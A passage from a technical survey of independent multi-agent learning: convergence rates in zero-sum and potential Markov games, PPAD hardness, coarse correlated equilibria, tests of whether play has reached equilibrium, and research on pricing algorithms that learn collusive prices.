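The optimal exponent does not guarantee fast learning. With ten actions, the 2026 bound of Fiegel and colleagues beats the 2025 bound only for gaps below about 10⁻⁷, although the proof was not optimized to reduce its factor d². Large constants can also make learning slow. The first phase of Zhang's algorithm is meant to halve an initial gap of at most 2. With ten actions and 90 per cent confidence, the algorithm's settings make this phase last at least 40 million rounds.

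Seeing actions helps this much only because the game is zero-sum. A player who has estimated its own payoff table also knows its opponent's. In a game with private costs, it would know only its own table and would still have to learn the opponent's objective from the opponent's behaviour.

### The same rate with states

In October 2026, Zhang's *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence* extended the t^(−1/4) rate to zero-sum Markov games in which players do not see each other's actions, under the same condition on travel times that Cai and colleagues used. No method can improve the exponent, because the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues holds for payoff tables, which are Markov games with one state.

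In the 2023 algorithm, the value estimates have two jobs. They average out noise, which calls for quick updates, and they define the table that the policies are learning, which calls for slow ones. Zhang uses a separate set of numbers for each job. Play is divided into periods, each of which ends once the players have visited every state:

1. During a period, the values w that define the tables stay fixed. At each visit to a state, the player updates its policy there with a log-barrier step.
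2. At the same visit, it updates a fast-moving average z(s) of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. At the end of the period, it moves each w(s) towards z(s) by at most a small fixed amount.
4. It then weakens the regularisation, but more slowly when z and w are far apart.

Every policy therefore gets at least one update before its table changes. The players exchange no messages, but both compute the same z, w and regularisation strength because they see the same states and, since the game is zero-sum, can recover the same rewards from their own payoffs. Players with private costs would compute different values.

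The bound on the gap is of order

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4)),

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions, which both must know. With two actions each, L = 10 and γ = 0.9, total discounted rewards lie between 0 and 10. For a gap of 1, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹² rounds before constants and logarithms. A player using the algorithm also approaches a best response to any opponent whose policy converges, whatever rule that opponent follows.

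### Potential games

Players can have different costs in a Markov potential game, which is a Markov game with a potential function of all the players' policies. In 2021 Stefanos Leonardos and co-authors proved that independent policy gradient, which is gradient play on the action probabilities in each state, converges to Nash equilibria in these games. With exact gradients, the number of updates needed to reach a gap of ε grows like 1/ε². When players estimate the gradients from their own payoffs, the number of sampled runs grows like 1/ε⁶, so reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of runs by a million.

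The upkeep game has a potential if each player works with the same probability in both states. If those probabilities are p₁ and p₂ and play starts in the low state, player i's cost is 0.8pᵢ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and the potential is

Φ = 0.8(p₁ + p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The slope of player 1's cost is p₂ − 0.2. If the players start at 0.3 and 0.1, player 1 works more and player 2 works less, until player 1 always works and player 2 never does. The game also has an equilibrium in which both work with probability 0.2. It is a saddle point of Φ, so gradient play avoids it, as it avoids the equal equilibrium of the running example. The players lose nothing by this, since their total cost is 1.6 at the saddle point and 0.8 when one player does all the work.

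The game no longer has a potential once policies can depend on the state. Suppose play starts in the high state. Player 1 either always works or always rests, and player 2 either always rests or works only in the high state.

| Change | Effect on the cost of the player who changes |
|---|---|
| Player 1 starts working while player 2 always rests | −0.200 |
| Player 2 starts working in the high state while player 1 always works | +0.400 |
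| Player 1 stops working while player 2 works in the high state | −0.467 |
| Player 2 stops working while player 1 always rests | +0.133 |

The policies are back where they started, but the effects sum to −0.133 instead of zero. As in LQ games, one player's policy affects the other player's effort by changing the state.

The costs within each state have a potential, since each player's current action affects only its own current cost. Leonardos and co-authors stress that this does not guarantee a potential for the whole game. It does if the players' actions do not affect how the state changes. Games in which all players have the same cost also have a potential, but then no player has a private objective.

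*Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, by Chinmay Maheshwari and co-authors, reverses the two learning speeds used by Cai and colleagues. Each player quickly updates its estimate of the payoff from each of its actions in each state, and slowly shifts its policy towards the action that looks best. Because policies change slowly, the others' behaviour is nearly constant while a player evaluates its options. In the zero-sum algorithms, the values have to change slowly instead, because they define the games that the players are learning to solve. The result for potential games describes where the policies end up in the long run, but doesn't bound how many rounds they take to get there.

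### Why Nash equilibrium is out of reach in general

Without zero-sum or potential structure, finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even when every payoff is known. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is complete for the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution because a path with a known starting point has to end somewhere, but the path may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and an algorithm for one would give algorithms for all.

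The result also covers approximate equilibria if the tolerance shrinks like a power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions. For a fixed tolerance ε, one method takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential.

This also limits learning, because if some independent learning rule reached equilibrium quickly in every game, one computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating all the players. The limit holds no matter how much the players observe, and it is separate from the limits on communication described earlier. It does not apply to two-player zero-sum payoff tables, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

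### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Independent learners can aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. It is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, from which a shared random device draws one. No player gains by deciding before the draw to ignore the device and always take one fixed action.

In the earlier payoff table, each player chooses a gain of 0.6 or 1. Suppose a fair coin determines which player uses 1, while the other uses 0.6. Each player's average cost is then 1.107. A player who ignored the coin would have an average cost of 1.210 by always using 0.6 and 1.369 by always using 1, so this arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

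It is not a Nash equilibrium, because Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently. If each tossed its own coin, each player's average cost would be 1.290, and a player could reduce its cost by 0.08 by always using 0.6.

With more actions, the difference can be larger. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors pays 1, a loss costs 1, and a tie pays both players 0.5. If the roll of a shared fair die selects the same action for both players, each earns 0.5. A player who committed beforehand to any single action would earn only 0.17 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not one of the correlated equilibria that Hart and Mas-Colell discuss, because those also rule out profitable deviations after the draw. When the roll selects rock, each player knows the opponent is about to play rock and would prefer paper.

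In a game given by a payoff table, players reach coarse correlated equilibria if each keeps its regret small, where regret is how much better it would have done by always using its best single action. The equilibrium is the distribution of play over all past rounds, weighted equally, and the strategies in any particular round may be far from it.

### V-learning

Chi Jin and co-authors and two other groups developed V-learning, which extends this idea to Markov games that last H steps. Each player stores one value for every state and step, rather than a table of joint actions. In each state, the player chooses actions with a standard bandit rule, using the immediate cost plus the value of the next state as the loss. The observation from the nth visit gets a weight of (H + 1)/(H + n). With H = 10, the 100th visit gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average, so early estimates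 made against untrained opponents soon lose their influence.

The number of games needed grows with the largest number of actions any one player has, not with the number of joint actions. With ten players who each have two actions, the relevant number is 2 instead of 1,024. Players need to see only the state and their own costs.

In the equilibrium that V-learning finds, the players act in a state by picking an earlier visit to it at random and using the policies they had then. As Yorulmaz and colleagues note, all the players have to pick the same visit. In the gain example, suppose the players used one pure equilibrium in half of their past visits and the other in the rest. If they pick a visit using a common random number, they reproduce the shared coin. If they pick visits separately, they get the arrangement with two coins, which is not an equilibrium. Players who don't know of one another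 cannot share a random number. V-learning also gives no guarantee about the costs that players incur while they are learning.

### Stationary coarse correlated equilibria and regret

V-learning's recipe depends on the step as well as the state. In a discounted game that never ends, it is more natural to look for a stationary equilibrium, which uses the same distribution every time the game is in a given state. In 2023 Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard, already with two players who take turns to move. When only one player moves in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, so relaxing Nash equilibrium to allow correlation no longer helps.

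Equilibria that depend on the step avoid the problem. A computer can start at the last step and work backwards, because at each step it has already computed the values for the next one. For a discounted game, it can stop after finitely many steps. With γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01. A stationary policy has no last step to start from and must be consistent with the values it produces.

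Dylan Foster and co-authors proved in 2023 that, in games of H steps, keeping regret small is also PPAD-hard for independent learners if regret counts deviations that may depend on the whole history. Yorulmaz and colleagues give a rule that achieves small regret, but slowly. After T games, the players' record of play is within order T^(−3/(3H+1)) of a coarse correlated equilibrium. The exponent is −3/4 with one step but about −0.1 with ten, where reducing the error by a factor of ten takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ times as many games.

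### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some hardness results for games relied on a stronger assumption than that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables n. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a logical formula with three terms in each clause. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes ETH. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n).

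The saving is small. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of the Anthropic type save nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that they also save nothing on problems whose translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables.

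Some results about approximate equilibria with an extra property, such as a nearly maximal total payoff, did assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017), by Aviad Rubinstein, describes the usual technique, which turns a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a game of size N ≈ 2^√n. If 3-SAT takes 2ⁿ steps, solving the game takes about N^(log N) steps.

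That premise is now known to be false, but a weaker one gives almost the same conclusion. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that the older Satisfiability Hypothesis remains plausible, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Under this hypothesis, the same construction gives a lower bound of N^((log N)^(1−2ε)), which still grows faster than any polynomial. A polynomial-time algorithm for these games could be used to solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n steps, far fewer than the October algorithms need.

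The technique does not apply to finding an arbitrary approximate equilibrium, so Rubinstein instead assumed ETH for PPAD. Under this assumption, the standard PPAD problem, in which two logical circuits of total size n describe a path and the task is to find an end of it, takes 2ⁿ steps, where the exponent may be divided by a fixed power of log n. It follows that finding an equilibrium within a small constant tolerance takes about N^(log N) steps, with a slightly smaller exponent, for two players with N actions each.

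The October algorithms solve the path problem faster, in at most about exp(n/√log n) steps, because the statement that a node is an end of the path translates into a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to n. ETH for PPAD is still consistent with this speedup, since it allows the exponent to shrink by powers of log n. Only a stricter version without that allowance is false. Yorulmaz and colleagues also assume ETH for PPAD when they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm finds accurate coarse correlated equilibria of discounted games as a mixture of polynomially many independent policies. Independent learners produce this kind of mixture over time.

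The other limits do not depend on ETH. Computing Nash equilibria, computing stationary coarse correlated equilibria and achieving small regret are all PPAD-hard, so none can be done in polynomial time unless PPAD-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. The t^(−1/4) limit and the communication bounds concern numbers of rounds and bits, so no advance in computation can affect them.

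## Checking whether play has reached an equilibrium, and which one

Players usually can't verify the conditions of the convergence theorems, because those conditions involve the other players' costs. They can still check whether play has reached an equilibrium, and which one.

### The deviation test

All players stop learning and keep their current policies. Each player in turn then searches for a policy that does better on its own objective while the others' policies stay fixed, records the improvement, and returns to its old policy. The largest improvement is the Nash gap. No player needs to know another's objective, because each faces an ordinary control problem and reports only its improvement.

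Suppose both players in the running example use a gain of 0.809. These gains minimise the players' total cost, and players with identical exploration noise reached them in earlier sections. Each player's cost is then 1.059. If player 2 keeps its gain, player 1 faces x(t+1) = 1.191x(t) + u₁(t). Its best gain is 0.576, which lowers its cost to 0.936. Player 2 could reduce its cost by the same amount by changing its gain alone, so the gap is 0.123 and the players are not at an equilibrium. Player 1's change would also raise player 2's cost to 1.456.

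A saving is easier to interpret as a share of the player's own cost, here about 12 per cent. Multiplying all the player's weights by ten would make the saving ten times larger without changing the player's behaviour.

A designer who trains policies in a simulator can freeze them by making copies. Firms that don't know of one another can't agree to hold their policies fixed, but Chu and colleagues' long epochs give each firm a period in which the others' policies rarely change.

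### What the test costs and what blurs it

A player that sees the state can add noise to its actions, fit a model and compute the best gain for that model. According to *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, the excess cost of this gain is proportional to the squared error of the model, so it falls as 1/N with N observations. If player 1 in the test above estimates the coefficient on the state as 1.241 instead of 1.191, it records a saving of 0.115 instead of 0.123. With twice the error, it records 0.091.

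The 1/N rate holds only once the model error is small. A policy computed from a poor model may fail to stabilise the system. Controllers designed to tolerate model error are guaranteed to be stable at larger errors, which makes them safer for tests on real equipment, but the guarantee on their excess cost is weaker.

A player that sees only its costs can search for its best response with the two-point estimates described earlier. Ignoring logarithms, this takes about 1/ε cost evaluations to come within ε of the best response (*Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024)). *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) reaches the same order for systems with random shocks by using regression to estimate the parts of the gradient.

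Noisy cost measurements increase the number of runs a player needs. If each run's cost has a random error with standard deviation 0.1, a player needs 200 runs of each policy to measure the difference in their costs to within about 0.01. Measuring it ten times more accurately takes a hundred times as many runs.

Noise also makes a player seem able to lower its cost when it can't. Suppose a player at an exact equilibrium tries 20 gains very close to its own, one run each, and picks the one with the lowest measured cost. On average, that gain will seem to lower its cost by 0.19. The player should choose its new gain from one set of runs and measure the change in cost on another.

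Leftover exploration has a similar effect. Suppose the running example has random shocks of variance 1, and both players use the equilibrium gain of 0.699 plus exploration noise of size 0.1. A player that switches off its own noise lowers its cost by about 0.022 per step, even though its gain was already the best. Both policies in a comparison should therefore contain the same amount of noise. The frozen opponent's noise matters less, because it raises the cost of every gain by the same proportion.

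If a player can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy, play is not at an equilibrium. If the player finds no such change, its search may have been poor. In an LQ game, a player searching while the others hold their gains fixed cannot get stuck at a feedback gain that is only locally best, but this is not guaranteed in other games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a program to beat fixed opponents in poker and compared its winnings with the exact maximum. Against an opponent that always calls, the program won 69 per cent of the maximum, while a simpler poker-specific search won 99 per cent. Against an opponent that plays at random, the program won 99 per cent and the simpler search 65 per cent. Using two different search methods is therefore an easy precaution.

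In finite games, checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2013) notes that a checker can verify an approximate equilibrium by sampling from the players' strategies and making only polynomially many payoff queries, whereas finding one can take exponentially many. Any test based on samples must allow either answer in some borderline cases. The test in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (2013) must accept every δ-equilibrium and reject anything that is not a (δ + ε)-equilibrium, but it may give either answer in between.

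### Why the others have to stand still

If the other players keep learning during the test, a player can lower its cost by deviating even from a true equilibrium. Suppose both players use a gain of 0.699 and player 1 tries 0.6. With player 2 frozen, player 1's cost rises from 1.159 to 1.201, so it correctly keeps 0.699. If player 2 instead best-responds to the change, it raises its gain to 0.814 and player 1's cost falls to 0.929. Player 1 would record a saving of 0.23, but only because its change led player 2 to do more.

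The test also has to use current data. When both players best-respond simultaneously, they can end up alternating between gains of 0.191 and 1.309, as described earlier. Each player fits its model to the previous epoch, when its opponent used the other gain, so its own gain is already optimal under that model. Current data reveal a gap in both cases. When both gains are 1.309, each player's cost is 3.18 and would fall to 0.38 if it alone switched to 0.191, so the gap is 2.80. When both gains are 0.191, both costs are infinite and either player could make its own finite by changing its gain alone, so the gap is infinite.

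### Signs that mislead

The cycle also shows that averages can mislead. Each player's average gain settles at 0.75, close to the equilibrium value of 0.699, and the gap would be only 0.033 if both players used 0.75. But the policies they actually use never come near an equilibrium. Detecting this requires testing the current policies, preferably at several consecutive updates, because a player that compares its gain with the one from two updates earlier sees no change.

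Low regret can hide the same problem. In the rock-paper-scissors game from the previous section, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.5 to each player. A shared die picks the same action for both players, so each earns 0.5 per round, while always playing one fixed action would earn only 0.17 on average. But in every round, either player could raise its payoff from 0.5 to 1 by switching to the action that beats its opponent's. Regret misses this because it compares a player's total payoff only with what one fixed action would have earned, while the deviation test measures what the player could gain by switching now.

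If a simulator always restarts from the same state, policies can appear to be in equilibrium even though parts of them are untested. Mazumdar and colleagues' theorem that every stationary point is an equilibrium requires starting states that vary in every direction. Suppose the running example had a second state variable y, with its own pair of actions that respond only to y. If every run starts at x = 1 and y = 0, then y stays at zero and the players' gains on y have no effect on their costs. The gradient in those gains is therefore zero, and a deviation test in the same simulator finds no benefit from changing them. Yet if both gains on y are zero, the first disturbance to y will double at every step. Random shocks or varied starting states would reveal this instability.

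Slow drift past a saddle is harder to detect because the gap stays small. In the earlier example of gradient play starting from gains of 0.71 and 0.69, the gap is below 0.0001 at the start, rises to about 0.003 when the gains are near 1.0 and 0.43, and falls again as the players approach one of the unequal equilibria. A test with a tolerance of 0.01 passes at every update, so the drift shows only in the policies, even though player 1's cost rises from 1.18 to 2.62.

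With heavy discounting, the gap can also be zero while the state grows without limit. Trials that are too short can make the gap look positive at an equilibrium. If every trial stops after two steps, a player at the equilibrium gain of 0.699 appears to reduce its cost by 0.37 when it cuts its gain to 0.13, because the cost of neglecting the state comes after the trial ends. With that gain, the state would grow by 17 per cent per step. Players should therefore also measure the closed loop to check whether the state grows.

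### When threats hold players at the joint optimum

The gap of 0.123 at the joint optimum is calculated with player 2's gain fixed at 0.809, whatever player 1 does. With memory, each player could instead use 0.809 as long as the other does, and switch permanently to 0.191 if the other ever deviates. After a deviation, the players would be at the equilibrium where the deviator supplies nearly all the control effort.

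From x = 1, player 1's lowest total cost from deviating is then 1.276, compared with 1.059 if it cooperates, so the joint optimum is an equilibrium in policies with memory. The threat has to be severe, because if the players instead reverted to the symmetric equilibrium, deviating would lower the deviator's cost to 1.01.

The deviation test still applies, but it has to hold the opponent's whole rule fixed, including how the opponent reacts to a deviation. The player under test has to try long deviations as well as short ones.

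Cooperation harms nobody in the running example, but the same behaviour among sellers is collusion, because the buyers, who are not players, pay the higher price.

### Pricing algorithms that learn high prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates pairs of firms that repeatedly set prices against each other. In the basic version, each firm chooses one of 15 prices and remembers only the last period's two prices, which gives 225 states. Each firm uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each state. The firm usually picks the price with the highest estimate and tries random prices less often over time. It observes prices and its own profit and cannot communicate with its rival.

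With a marginal cost of 1, the single-period Nash equilibrium price is 1.473, and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.925. The firms' profits ended about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Prices were also high when costs or demand differed between firms, and when there were more than two firms.

To find out why the prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival also lowered its price, and both prices then climbed back. They interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. The threat of such punishment could make high prices an equilibrium.

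Field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a study by Assad and co-authors, which found that in local markets with two firms, margins rose once both used pricing software, with no such increase when only one did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that the rise was almost a third and took a couple of years.

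Q-learning is far too slow to explain that, because it needs about a million periods, or more than a century of hourly price changes. Frick replaced it with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to learn from batches of past observations and generalises between similar prices. Some pairs of firms then reached stable high prices in about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly changes. In 36 per cent of the cases Frick tested, a one-period deviation did not raise profit. In the others, it usually raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent.

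### Equilibrium or failed learning

Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, judged at the prices the firms visited, and that the average firm lost only 0.2 per cent by not optimising. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, 2026) applied the full deviation test and reached a very different conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of firms in the same market for two million periods each, froze the policies, and computed each firm's exact best response to its partner's complete pricing rule.

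The high prices reappeared, averaging two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The apparent punishment also reappeared, and a one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But the best deviation of any length raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both firms were best-responding in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the disagreement to the different deviations each side considered. In their reading, the earlier procedure lets a firm change its price once and then return to its learned policy, and it tests this deviation only in states that the firms visit. A longer deviation can pass through states the firms never visit, where their stored estimates are mostly untrained.

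Their other tests also count against the idea of a threat:

- When they forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, as it did after an undercut.
- They paired each firm with a rival programmed to cooperate until someone undercuts it and then to price competitively for ever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the firms undercut it.
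- When they matched firms from different training runs, without further learning, prices fell from 67 per cent of the way to the monopoly price to 13 per cent.

The training differed somewhat from the original, with a fixed number of periods and regular restarts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, and the best deviation gained 10.4 per cent. Longer training therefore reduces the gain from deviating but does not eliminate it, although five pairs is a small sample. They also found that finer price grids weaken the effect. With 200 possible prices and the same training time, prices ended only 23 per cent of the way to the monopoly price.

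For Q-learning in this market, the evidence favours failed learning. The firms stop experimenting before they discover the profitable deviations. Frick's results don't establish whether newer algorithms reach an equilibrium, because a pair can pass the one-period test and still be far from equilibrium, as most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs did. Running the full test on those policies would be more informative than measuring prices again.

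Other work finds high prices without threats, including *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, described earlier. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison of Q-learners without memory, in which firms that learn what every price would have earned reach competitive prices, while firms that see only the profit from the price they chose end up with higher prices. A review in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that collusion also breaks down when exploration favours low prices.

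The distinction matters for regulators. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that learning algorithms inevitably exchange information through the market, so a ban on overt communication does not address how they coordinate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that a regulator can disrupt the pairing even when there is no threat to detect, for example through the entry of a new firm, but firms that keep learning may coordinate again.

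The test is also harder for an outside auditor, because it requires each player's own cost. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports that an audit can clear sellers with high prices if their true costs are unknown, since the prices look competitive for sellers with higher costs. Similarly, in the running example, an auditor who doesn't know the players' weights on the state could mistake gains of 0.809 for an equilibrium between players whose weights are both 1.15, when the weights are actually 0.25.

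### Which equilibrium the players reach

Passing the deviation test doesn't mean that the outcome is a good one. In the running example, the costs from x = 1 are:

| Gains | Closed loop | Total cost | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.809 and 0.809 (joint optimum) | 0.382 | 2.118 | 0.123 |
| 0.699 and 0.699 (symmetric equilibrium) | 0.603 | 2.318 | 0 |
| 1.309 and 0.191 (asymmetric equilibria) | 0.5 | 3.000 | 0 |

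The players' combined cost is 9 per cent above the joint optimum at the symmetric equilibrium and 42 per cent above it at the asymmetric ones. The players disagree about which equilibrium is best, because the player with the low gain at an asymmetric equilibrium has a cost of 0.382 there, compared with 1.159 at the symmetric equilibrium.

In Chu and colleagues' game with two known stable equilibria, the players reached the one with the higher total cost almost five times as often as the other. Total cost at that equilibrium is about 39 per cent higher, calculated from the cost formula.

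The starting point and the order of moves together decide who carries the burden. Suppose player 1 starts with a gain of 0.8 and player 2 with 0.75:

| Learning rule | Player 1's final cost | Player 2's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow their gradients in small steps | 2.618 | 0.382 |
| Best responses in turn, player 1 first | 0.382 | 2.618 |
| Best responses in turn, player 2 first | 2.618 | 0.382 |
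| Simultaneous best responses | cycles | cycles |

So the same starting gains can lead to opposite outcomes. A designer who controls the training could choose the starting gains and the order, but when players are independent, the outcome depends on their timing.

The order in which players update also affects whether they converge. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) studies a method in which players update one after another and every intermediate set of gains keeps the system stable. In its three-player example, stronger noise weakens convergence near the equilibrium and changes which order works best.

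Publishing aggregate information doesn't change which policies are equilibria. It sped up learning in the markets Chu and colleagues studied, but those had only one equilibrium.

Published totals also make deviations easier to see, which matters if players use threats. Suppose shocks of variance 1 hit the running example and player 2 quietly lowers its gain from 0.809 to 0.576. If player 1 knows the dynamics but sees only the state, it needs about 45 steps to detect the change at two standard errors. If it can see the total of both actions, and player 2 adds no noise to its own, one step is enough. Faster detection could help the two players hold the joint optimum, but it could also help competing sellers keep prices high.
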